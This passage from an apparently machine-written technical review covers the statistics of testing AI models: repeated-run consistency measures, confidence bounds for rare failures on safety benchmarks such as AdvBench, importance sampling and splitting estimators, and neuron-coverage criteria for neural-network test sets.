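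Success seems to be less repeatable on hard tasks. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), a test on planning and optimisation problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 18 easy tasks at least once in three attempts and seven of those every time. It solved 11 hard tasks at least once, but only one of them every time. Repeatability also varied with the kind of task in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which sorts its tasks into "go", "divert" and "stop". On "stop" tasks, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3, meaning that it solved all three times every task it solved at least once. On "divert" tasks, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero, and the best scored 11%.

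It is less clear whether more capable models are more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency often falls as models get larger, and that overall reliability improved little over 24 months of releases. In the runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, however, the stronger agent looked more dependable. The agent built on Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks on average and had a pass^5 of 49.1%, compared with 34.4% and 15.5% for the one built on DeepSWE-preview.

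Part of the disagreement may come from the measures. Rabanser and colleagues score each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the agent's success rate. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time, so a weak model that reliably fails gets a high score but a low pass^5. With five runs, an agent that succeeds half the time scores about 0.2 on average rather than 0, because its observed success rate is never exactly half and is sometimes far from it.

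Repeated-run measures also help explain what an update has changed. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after extra training on the office tasks. Its average success rate on 104 bank support tasks rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, although its success rate fell on 28 of them. Across all the tasks, pass@20 hardly changed. The training mostly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already solve some of the time.

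### More runs or more tasks?

Repeating runs improves an estimate only up to a point. With *M* tasks and *N* runs of each, the squared standard error of the average success rate is

*V*(between tasks)/*M* + *V*(within tasks)/(*M* × *N*)

The first term reflects how much the success probability differs from task to task, and the second how much results vary between runs of the same task. Running each task more times shrinks only the second term. All the variation is between tasks for the steady model and within tasks for the erratic one. With 100 tasks and one run of each, the standard error is 4 points for both models. With ten runs of each, it is still 4 points for the steady model but 1.3 for the erratic one.

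Treating repeated runs of the same task as independent evidence is a common mistake that makes results look more precise than they are. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. Treating the 400 results as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points, when the correct figure was 7.3. A confidence interval based on the smaller figure would be about a third as wide as it should be.

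The correct figure depends on what the tester wants to estimate. If the 20 tasks represent a wider population, such as all the requests a company's customers might make, repeating them does not reduce the uncertainty about untested tasks. If the tester cares only about those 20 tasks, the first term drops out, and enough runs can make the estimate as precise as needed. The formula also assumes that the testers drew the tasks at random instead of picking them by hand.

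### Variations that nobody listed

Tests of this kind cover only the variations their designers thought of. Rabanser and colleagues recorded nearly perfect scores for faults and altered formats, which may mean that agents cope well with such problems or that the problems were too easy. They note that their changes are only a subset of what agents meet in practice.

Good performance on one tested variation can be weak evidence of good performance on similar ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training a network on one kind of blur did not make it robust to other kinds. They therefore discourage training on the ImageNet-C corruptions, because a model trained on them could score well without being more robust to others. ImageNet-C also applies corruptions one at a time, whereas a photograph taken from a moving car in fog combines motion blur and fog.

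Hendrycks and Dietterich define the quantity of interest as average accuracy over corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs in the real world, but the mCE weights all 15 equally. A delivery company in a dry country might encounter strong sunlight every day but never snow. If it knows roughly how often each condition occurs, it can reweight the published error rates, and the ranking of models may change.

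Rabanser and colleagues recommend replacing fixed test sets with generators that let testers rename fields, reorder responses or raise the rate of faults, and repeating the tests as conditions change after release. Generators make it harder to tune a model to known tests, but someone still has to decide what they can vary.

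## Estimating rare failures from limited samples

Suppose a tester runs a model on 1,000 inputs and sees no failures. The tester wants to estimate the failure probability, the chance that an input drawn from a stated source makes the model fail. The estimate is zero, but the true value could be higher, because a model that fails on one in 5,000 inputs will usually get through 1,000 without a failure.

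### What a clean result shows

If the failure probability is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a model completes 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure probability is about 0.3%. Any higher probability would produce a run without failures less than 5% of the time. If people then use the model a million times, the test result is compatible with about 3,000 failures. For large *n*, the bound after *n* trials without a failure is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure.

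*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to published safety benchmarks. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a model that produces no harmful answers to them has an upper bound of 0.57% on its failure probability. The table shows how often models with different failure probabilities would produce no failures by chance.

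| Trials | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% | 99.5% |
| 2,100 | under 0.1% | 12.2% | 81.1% | 97.9% |
| 10,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 36.8% | 90.5% |
| 100,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 36.8% |

A run of 520 prompts with no failures is strong evidence against a failure probability of 1 in 100 but very weak evidence against 1 in 1,000. It is also of little use for showing that a fix has worked. When a developer tries to halve a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, a run with no failures is 77% as likely if the fix did nothing as if it worked. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are large enough for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

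A published failure rate of 0% is hard to interpret without the number of trials. It could mean no failures in 50 trials or, after rounding, four in 1,000. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) makes this point in an audit of reports from several large developers. Some developers counted tasks on which the model had up to 30 attempts, and these counts can't be treated as numbers of independent trials.

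### The exact interval

The standard interval for a small number of failures is the Clopper-Pearson interval, published in 1934. It uses the exact probabilities of each possible count instead of a bell curve. With *k* failures in *n* trials, the 95% interval runs from *L* to *U*, where

P(*k* or more failures if the failure probability is *L*) = 0.025

P(*k* or fewer failures if the failure probability is *U*) = 0.025

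and the probability of exactly *j* failures is C(*n*, *j*) *p*^*j* (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*j*), with C(*n*, *j*) for the number of ways to choose *j* trials out of *n*. If *k* is zero, *L* is zero. The upper end for 1,000 clean trials is then 0.37%, slightly above the earlier 0.3%, because this version splits the 5% between the two ends. Testers who care only about the upper end can put the whole 5% there.

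Each failure seen in testing raises the number of trials needed to show that the failure probability is below a given threshold. *CORE-RL* (2026), on testing learned control policies, calculates that showing with 90% confidence that this probability is below 5% takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two.

Testers have to choose the number of trials in advance. Suppose a team plans 45 trials but extends the test to 77 after one failure and to 105 after two. A model with a failure probability of exactly 5% should pass at most 10% of the time, but under this plan it passes about 18% of the time because it gets three chances to pass.

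Developers do want to look at results as they arrive and stop when they have seen enough. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, devised a bound that stays valid however often they look. It covers the chance that the next session will produce a kind of failure nobody has seen before, since developers can often fix or plan for the kinds they know. For each candidate probability *u*, imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and picks a stake λ between 0 and 1:

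1. After a session with no new kind of failure, the gambler's money is multiplied by 1 + λ*u*.
2. After a session with a new kind, it is multiplied by 1 + λ*u* − λ.
3. If the true probability is *u* or more, the gambler can't expect to gain, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%.
4. Once the gambler has $20, the tester can therefore rule out *u* and everything above it.

The full method averages over many stakes and starting times. On real sessions with coding agents, it gave tighter bounds than an older method that allows only one look at the data. It still needs a consistent rule for deciding whether a failure is new.

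### Independent draws from the source that matters

The Clopper-Pearson interval assumes that every trial is an independent draw from the same source. Benchmark prompts often break this assumption because many are variants of a few templates. A common correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. With 40 templates, 25 variants of each and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 prompts count as about 294 independent ones, and the upper bound after a run with no failures rises from 0.3% to about 1%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the clustering where it matters.

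The unit of counting can also be wrong. Kaur gives the example of the Claude 2 model card, which reports that four of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The interval for that share is 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so readers can't calculate how often a response is harmful, which is closer to what users experience. Similarly, if an expert sends 100 prompts and bases each on the reply to the last, the whole sequence is one trial.

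A test with no failures on inputs from one source doesn't bound the failure rate on inputs from another unless something links the two sources. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Because the queries came from ordinary users, the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

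### Adaptive multilevel splitting

When failures are very rare, estimating their probability by random sampling takes a very large number of trials, even if the test inputs come from the same distribution as those in deployment. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) gives the number of random trials needed to estimate a failure probability *p* with relative error ε as roughly (1 − *p*)/(*p*ε²). For a probability of one in a million and an error of 10%, that is 100 million trials. Most of those trials would be successes, which don't show how close the model came to failing.

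Adaptive multilevel splitting uses that missing information. It needs a score that measures how close each input is to causing a failure. For an image classifier, the score can be the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the correct one, so that zero or more means failure. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, proceed as follows:

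1. Draw 10,000 inputs at random from the source, such as random changes to a photograph within a size limit.
2. Score them all and set a threshold that the top 10% reach.
3. Discard the rest, and copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 inputs again.
4. Move each copy by 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the threshold or outside the source. This spreads the copies out over the region above the threshold.
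5. Repeat from step 2 with the new inputs until the threshold reaches zero.
6. Multiply the shares that survived each round.

If six rounds each keep 10% of their inputs, and 30% of the inputs in the last round are failures, the estimated failure probability is 0.1⁶ × 0.3, or three in ten million. Each round only has to find events that happen at least a tenth of the time. If the running product falls below a preset minimum, the software stops and returns zero, because failure may be impossible.

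Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already settled 500 properties of the network and found that 172 could be violated. Splitting found violations of all 172, while random sampling missed eight even with 10 billion draws per property. A typical run took about three seconds with splitting and three minutes with random sampling. On an image network with about two million parameters, the two methods agreed wherever failures were common enough for a comparison.

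Norden and colleagues combined splitting with importance sampling to test OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system, in simulated highway traffic. They estimated one failure per 1,250 miles, using about a hundredth of the simulations random sampling would have needed. The estimate depends on how realistically the simulated drivers behave.

Splitting is harder to apply to a chatbot because an answer is usually either harmful or not, and there may be no score in between. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) shift sampling towards partly written answers that seem more likely to end in failure. They draw all their samples from the original model.

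*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) studies failures that can be measured on a natural scale, including answers that are far too long. Its method, RareTrap, needs only prompts and responses. It uses a small separate model to turn 200 random numbers into a 40-token prompt, then applies splitting to the random numbers. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, the thresholds were 878, 1,719, 8,118 and 20,000 tokens, and the estimated probability of reaching the last was about 1 in 3,000. This estimate took 3,700 prompts. The same number of randomly sampled prompts would have produced, on average, about one answer that long. For GPT-5.4 the estimate was 1.3%.

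These figures describe the artificial prompts, and Eshra and colleagues say that their results do not show how common the behaviour is after release. Switching to a different small model to generate the prompts changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with random sampling in four set-ups and the two agreed, but they make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events.

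### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws from a distribution in which failures are common and then corrects for the difference. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use it to estimate how often a language model gives a harmful answer to a particular request. They sample *k* answers from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers much more often. For each answer *x*ᵢ, *p*(*x*ᵢ) is the probability that the original model would write it, *q*(*x*ᵢ) is the probability under the altered model, and *h*(*x*ᵢ) is 1 if the grader judges it harmful and 0 if not. Then

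estimate = (1/*k*) Σᵢ [*p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ)] × *h*(*x*ᵢ)

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the altered model gives one 20% of the time. Out of 500 answers from the altered model, about 100 are harmful. If each of these is 2,000 times less likely under the original model, it counts as 0.0005 of a failure. Together they count as 0.05 of a failure, and dividing by 500 gives an estimated failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Sampling from the original model would take 10,000 answers on average to find one failure.

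Angell and colleagues tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Importance sampling matched random sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and it could estimate failure probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The evidence is weaker for the rarest failures, because the estimates used for comparison came from 10,000 random samples per request. With that many samples, a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 produces about ten failures and a confidence interval from 0.05% to 0.18%, while a probability of 1 in 10,000 produces about one failure. The comparison also left out requests for which random sampling found no failures, where mistakes would be hardest to notice.

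If the original model sometimes fails in a way that the altered model almost never does, the samples will probably miss that kind of failure and the estimate will be too low. Testers also need access to the model's internal values, so outsiders can't use this version of the method on most commercial models.

The same approach works for inputs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a method that learns which inputs tend to cause errors, samples those more heavily and reweights the results. The method estimated error rates between 0.1% and 0.01% with a relative standard error of about 1%. Among models that all scored above 99.9%, error rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4. An ordinary test of a few thousand questions would be unlikely to detect that gap.

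*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared several estimators on very small language models, using events with true probabilities from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Importance sampling over input text often found no input that triggered the event and so returned zero. Another method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. A version of splitting that worked on the models' internal signals was less biased, and it generally did best when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the method that tended to overestimate could do better. Testers should therefore decide how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it before they choose an estimator.

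### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

A developer who has tested 1,000 requests may want to know how the model will handle the worst of the next 100,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast this from the pattern among the riskiest requests already tested:

1. For each request, measure the probability *p* that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour.
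2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*). The score rises with *p* and spreads very small probabilities out.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*, where *S*(ψ) is the share of requests that score above ψ.
4. To forecast the worst of *n* requests, find the score at which the line gives a share of 1/*n*, and convert it back with *p* = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 requests has a probability of one in a million, which is a score of about −2.63, and the fitted line rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in requests. The forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 requests is then a score of −1.63, or a probability of about 0.6%. Small errors in the slope change this forecast substantially. A rise of 0.4 would give 0.2%, and a rise of 0.6 would give 1.6%.

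The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the largest of many draws follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail. The logarithm of the share of draws above a high value then falls in a straight line as that value rises. Jones and colleagues give an informal argument for expecting this pattern here, but rely mainly on the fit to data.

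To measure tiny probabilities with little compute, the researchers mostly calculated the chance that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. This leaves out other wordings with the same meaning. In a smaller experiment, they instead sampled many answers per request, and the forecasts remained fairly accurate.

Forecasts in the misuse tests used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. They were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. For forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, the share within a factor of ten was 86%. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

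The average error across the worst-request forecasts was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Such forecasts can help developers decide where to test more, but they are poor evidence that a model is safe.

### Proved lower bounds

Splitting, importance sampling and extrapolation all produce estimates that can be too high or too low. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) instead gives a proven lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer to a given prompt. A language model writes one word piece at a time and assigns a probability to each option, so its possible answers form a tree. The probability of reaching a point in the tree is the product of the probabilities on the path to it. The paper's software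 explores the branches that look most likely to turn harmful and adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones it finds. Unexplored branches can only add to the total, so the sum is a valid lower bound even if the search is poor.

In one experiment on Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, random sampling and the tree search could each generate 1,000 tokens. Random sampling found no harmful answers, which gave a 95% interval of 0 to 5.2% for the probability of one. The tree search proved that this probability was at least about 4 in 10 million. The model can therefore fail on this prompt, but the upper and lower bounds on its failure rate differ by a factor of about 100,000.

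Like a successful attack, a lower bound on a model's failure rate proves that failures exist. It also puts a minimum on their frequency, but it can't certify that the model is safe. The proof depends on how harm is defined. In this experiment, an answer counted as harmful if it contained any of three listed phrases, whether or not it would have helped anyone.

### Fixed inputs, reliable graders and smooth tails

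Every estimate here applies to a fixed source of inputs, and small changes to that source can matter more than the choice of method. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% under the most effective rewording. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model handles the request in general. Replaying real conversations makes the inputs more like actual use, but attackers can search for wordings that produce harmful answers. Webb and colleagues say that their method may not be appropriate against an effective adversary, who needs only one failure, however rare.

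Grader errors are also more damaging when failures are rare, because false alarms can outnumber real failures. Importance sampling can make this worse. In the earlier example, harmless answers have an average weight of about 1.25, so a single false alarm among 500 samples adds about 0.25% to the estimate, 25 times the true failure probability. Testers should have people read the few answers that contribute most to the estimate.

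Extrapolation can also fail because the tail may not be smooth. Suppose one request in 50,000 contains an unusual phrase that makes the model drop its safeguards. A test of 1,000 requests has only a 2% chance of including the phrase, and without it the ten riskiest requests may show no sign of the problem. The fitted line would then be badly wrong about requests containing the phrase, even though it was accurate for all the others. Splitting can miss the phrase too, because it finds failures by way of near-failures, and here there may be none.

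Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts only up to 1,000 times the size of the test, since checking further would have required millions or billions of requests. They expect the method to extend to deployments of that size but haven't tested it there.

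## Coverage: how much of the model or its inputs a test set exercises

A random test can miss a rare kind of input entirely without the results showing it. Coverage measures are meant to reveal such gaps. A coverage criterion lists what a test set must exercise, and testers compute the share it has exercised. The list may consist of parts of the model, such as its neurons, or kinds of input, such as signs seen in fog at night.

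### Why code coverage does not carry over

Coverage comes from ordinary software testing. Suppose a postage program has four lines: it sets the price to £5, checks whether the parcel weighs more than 20 kilograms, adds £10 if it does, and prints a label. A test with a 3-kilogram parcel runs three of the four lines, so its statement coverage is 75%. If the programmer typed £100 instead of £10, only a test with a parcel over 20 kilograms would reveal the mistake, and one such test would be enough.

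This works because one heavy parcel can stand in for all the others. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) state the assumption that inputs that run the same code either all fail or all succeed. Even in ordinary software, full coverage doesn't prove that a program is correct, but a line that no test has run is a clear warning.

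A neural network runs nearly the same code on every input, whether a stop sign or a speed limit sign, so a single photograph gives almost 100% statement coverage. The model's mistakes come from the millions of weights set in training, which are not divided into separate lines of code for different cases. Adversarial examples also contradict the assumption that similar inputs succeed or fail together.

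### Neuron coverage and its finer versions

DeepXplore, a testing tool that Kexin Pei and colleagues presented in 2017, replaced lines of code with neurons. A neuron counts as activated if its output exceeds a threshold *t* on at least one test input, and

neuron coverage = (number of activated neurons) / (number of neurons)

DeepGauge, which Lei Ma and colleagues published in 2018, added finer criteria. Most of them require testers to run the training data through the network first and record each neuron's lowest and highest output.

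- K-multisection coverage divides each neuron's range into *k* equal sections and gives the share of all sections that the test inputs reach.
- Boundary coverage gives the share of out-of-range regions reached, counting one region below and one above each neuron's range.
- Strong activation coverage counts only the regions above the range.
- Top-*k* coverage gives the share of neurons that are among the *k* strongest in their layer for at least one input.

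Here are invented outputs for a layer of four neurons, each of which ranged from 0 to 10 on the training data:

| Neuron | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 | Photograph 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 7 | 12 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0, the photographs activate A, B and C, so neuron coverage is 75%. With a threshold of 6, they activate only A, so neuron coverage is 25%. If each neuron's range is divided into five sections, A, B and C each reach two and D reaches one, so K-multisection coverage is 7 out of 20, or 35%. A's output of 12 lies above its range, so strong activation coverage is one of four neurons, or 25%, and boundary coverage is one of eight boundary regions, or 12.5%. C has the highest output on the first photograph and A has the highest on the other two, so top-1 coverage is 50%.

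The choice of threshold matters just as much in real models. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, measured neuron coverage on language models with 5,000 sentences that each model classified correctly. For BERT, an older Google model, coverage was 100% at a threshold of 0.25 and 83.0% at 0.75. For Llama 2, it was 96.6% and 37.1% at the same thresholds. Once coverage reaches 100%, further tests can't raise it, however valuable they are.

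Surprise coverage, which Jinhan Kim and colleagues introduced in 2019, is based on how far the neurons' outputs for each test input are from those that the training data produced. This distance has no upper limit, so testers choose a range, divide it into buckets, and report the share of buckets that contain at least one test input. With ten equal buckets from 0 to 100, photographs at distances of 4, 7 and 35 fall into two buckets, so coverage is 20%.

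### A measure without thresholds

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, argue that a neuron is a poor counterpart to a line of code. A line that doesn't run has no effect, but a neuron whose output is below the coverage threshold still passes that output on and can influence the model's answer. Neurons in a layer also work together. In a layer of four neurons, one input that activates all of them and another that activates none would cover both states of every neuron, but only two of the 16 possible combinations.

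Their alternative, Neural Coverage, measures how widely a layer's outputs spread over the test set. It uses the variance of each neuron, which is the average squared distance of its outputs from their mean, and the covariance of each pair, which measures how strongly two neurons vary together. For a layer with *m* neurons,

layer score = (1/*m*²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(*i*, *j*)|

where cov(*i*, *i*) is the variance of neuron *i*. The score for the network is the sum over its layers.

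Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show that this score can fall when testers add tests. Suppose two test inputs produce outputs of +10 and −10 in one neuron. The mean is 0 and the variance is (100 + 100)/2 = 100. Adding two inputs with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5, so the larger test set scores worse even though it includes the original two inputs.

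A coverage score should never fall when tests are added, because new tests can't undo what earlier ones exercised. If it can fall, a team can raise its score by deleting tests. Here the team would delete the two tests with moderate outputs, which could be valuable borderline cases.

Yuan and colleagues proposed counting a new input only if it raises the score. The result then depends on the order of the tests, so two teams with identical tests could report different coverage. If the inputs at ±5 come first, they give a variance of 25, and the inputs at ±10 raise it to 62.5. If the inputs at ±10 come first, they give a variance of 100, and the inputs at ±5 are not counted because they would lower it.

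The effect is smaller on real networks but still a nuisance. Kim and colleagues ran the same test images through three networks in 20 random orders. Depending on the network, the lowest score was 0.84% to 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10 and 7.46% to 10.42% below it on ImageNet. If Neural Coverage rose by 5% on ImageNet after a developer added tests, they could not tell whether the tests or the order had caused it.

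The score also has no maximum, so a variance of 100 does not show how much is left to test or when to stop. A programmer whose tests run 80% of the lines, by contrast, knows that a fifth of them remain and can set a target. The last layer supplied more than 89% of the total in every network that Kim and colleagues examined, so a score meant to describe the whole network mostly describes one layer.

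Criteria that count regions avoid these problems because the number of regions is fixed and a region stays covered once a test reaches it, regardless of test order. But someone has to choose the thresholds or sections. Kim and colleagues leave open whether any criterion can avoid both the original problems and the need for such choices. They accept that Neural Coverage may still help software that generates test inputs, where the aim is only to increase a number.

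### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Three studies over seven years give little evidence that coverage helps testers find errors or build better models. Either benefit would make it worth measuring, whatever its mathematical defects.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, trained 25 image classifiers, attacked them, and retrained each one separately on three sets of adversarial images, which gave 100 models in all. They compared coverage with measures of robustness, including the CLEVER score, which estimates how much an input must change before the model can make an error. Models with higher neuron coverage tended to be slightly less robust by this score, with correlations between −0.16 and −0.29. Gains in coverage from adding adversarial images also did not indicate how much retraining would improve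 robustness.

The first of these results doesn't show whether a test set with higher coverage finds more of a given model's faults. Dong and colleagues kept the test images the same and compared models, so their result shows only that high coverage doesn't indicate a robust model.

Many misclassified images share a cause, so Aghababaeyan and colleagues grouped similar errors into clusters and counted each cluster as one fault. To check this approach, they retrained one network on most of the images in a cluster. Its accuracy on the rest of that cluster rose from zero to 67% on average, compared with 28% on other clusters. The clusters are therefore imperfect but reasonable stand-ins for distinct faults.

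They then drew 60 random test sets of each of several sizes and checked whether the ones with higher coverage contained more faults. On four small image classifiers, the correlation between neuron coverage and the number of faults ranged from −0.22 to 0.29, and only two of 20 correlations were statistically significant. Geometric diversity correlated more strongly with the number of faults, at 0.25 to 0.39, and it needs no access to the tested model. A separate, pre-trained network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the score is the volume these lists span, which is larger when the images differ more.

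Diversity is a better guide to faults than coverage in this study, but not a strong one. Its correlation of 0.3 means that diversity accounts for about 9% of the variation in how the test sets rank by faults. With 60 test sets, a correlation must reach about 0.25 to be distinguishable from zero, so the study could have missed a weak benefit from coverage.

Ren and colleagues asked the same question about language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They took 5,000 sentences that a model classified correctly and made noisy copies, which the model still classified correctly, and adversarial copies, which it misclassified. If coverage responds to errors, adding the adversarial copies should raise it much more than adding the noisy ones.

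Adversarial copies of the inputs raised coverage hardly more than noise copies did. For strong activation coverage in models of the type behind most chatbots, noise copies added 21.8 percentage points and adversarial copies 22.6. Across all criteria, the paper's main figure is that adversarial inputs added only 0.32% more coverage than noise, though one passage in its results gives 0.28%. In repeated runs, the difference was unlikely to be due to chance for several criteria. But almost all of the increase came from the inputs being new, so a tester can learn almost nothing from a rise in coverage about whether the new tests contain errors.

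### Coverage as a guide for generating tests

Coverage can also steer a search for failures. Ren and colleagues started with 1,000 sentences, and software made small changes to them, such as replacing a word with a synonym. If a changed sentence raised coverage, the software kept it as a starting point for further changes. The researchers then counted how many of the 10,000 generated inputs were adversarial:

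| Guidance | Adversarial inputs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 1,589 | 15.89% |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 16.04% |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 18.15% |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 | 18.01% |
| All three | 2,045 | 20.45% |

The paper's abstract gives the gain as 4.56% and its introduction as 3.35%. The counts support a gain of 4.56 percentage points, which means the combined guidance produced 29% more adversarial inputs than random changes did. Neuron coverage alone produced 15 more adversarial inputs than random changes, a difference that could easily be chance.

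This is the best result for coverage in the three studies, but it requires extra computation, and the comparison is only with random changes, a weak baseline. Unlike an attack such as PGD, coverage guidance favors any input that increases coverage, whether or not that input brings the model closer to an error. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work that found coverage often less effective than adversarial methods.

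### What the defenders retain

There is some evidence that coverage reflects the diversity of a test set. Ren and colleagues measured coverage on 5,000 different sentences and on two sets of near-copies made from a small number of sentences, one also of 5,000 and the other larger. They expected the different sentences to have the highest coverage and the smaller set of near-copies the lowest. This order held in 26 of 33 cases on classification tasks and 18 of 22 on translation and summarisation. Most exceptions came from Neural Coverage and from neuron coverage with a low threshold.

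They also tested whether coverage reflects class balance. A set with 2,500 sentences from each of two classes should score higher than 5,000 sentences from one class, which should score higher than 2,500 from that class. This order held in 30 of 33 cases.

Kim and colleagues dispute the first kind of comparison, which Yuan and colleagues had used. Near-copies can look repetitive to a person and still produce varied activity inside a network. On CIFAR-10, they found that noisy copies of 100 well-chosen images retained most of the full test set's diversity by one measure of neuron activity. They also made 101 faulty versions of a network by planting the kinds of mistakes a developer might make. The ordinary test images exposed 44 of these, and slightly altered images that had not changed the network's answers exposed 46. The difference is too small to show that the altered images are better,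 but the result is evidence against the assumption that they must be worse.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and diversity when they compared ordinary random samples. The most likely explanation for the conflict is the size of the differences between the test sets. Coverage can distinguish 5,000 different sentences from thousands of near-copies, or a test set with two classes from a test set with one, but it can't distinguish one reasonable test set from another. A tester can usually detect such obvious faults with less effort by counting classes and searching for near-duplicates.

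### Covering conditions and combinations

Testers can also measure coverage of the inputs without looking inside the model. They list the conditions in which the model is supposed to work and check which ones the test set includes. For a sign-reader, these might be types of weather, levels of light and states of the camera lens. Gaps in this coverage are easy to interpret, so a developer will find "no photographs taken at dusk" more useful than "neuron 4,071 never exceeded 0.75".

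Conditions also occur together, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten perturbations form 45 pairs. If each perturbation has five levels, each pair has 25 combinations of levels, which makes 1,125 pairs of settings. Combining all ten perturbations gives 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. Testing 10,000 photographs under each one would take almost 98 billion runs of the model.

Combinatorial testing, a technique from ordinary software, covers every pair without covering every full combination. The set of tests that achieves this is called a covering array. With three conditions that each have two levels, there are eight full combinations, but four tests are enough:

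| Test | Weather | Light | Lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | Day | Clean |
| 2 | Clear | Night | Dirty |
| 3 | Fog | Day | Dirty |
| 4 | Fog | Night | Clean |

Every pair appears in the table, including fog at night, fog with a dirty lens, and night with a dirty lens. With ten perturbations, each test sets a level for all ten and so covers 45 of the 1,125 pairs. Covering every pair takes at least 25 tests, and a few dozen well-chosen ones are enough.

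But the four tests never combine fog, night and a dirty lens. If the sign-reader fails only when all three are present, they will miss the failure despite 100% pair coverage. As Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) explain in *TestifAI*, the technique assumes that most failures need only a small number of interacting factors. That is plausible for a program with explicit rules. In a network, small losses of contrast and sharpness can add up until the model cannot read the sign, even though no pair of changes does much damage.

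A network also rarely gets all signs right or all signs wrong under a given combination of conditions. It might read 90% of signs correctly in fog and 70% in fog at night, so testers need many photographs of each combination to estimate the network's accuracy on it.

Some researchers apply the same technique to features learned from the data. Kim and colleagues describe input distribution coverage, in which a second network compresses each input into a short list of features, and testers measure how many combinations of feature values the test set includes. They report that this measure correlates strongly with fault detection. The learned features may not match any condition a person could name, which makes gaps in coverage harder to fill.

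### Predicting combinations from pairs

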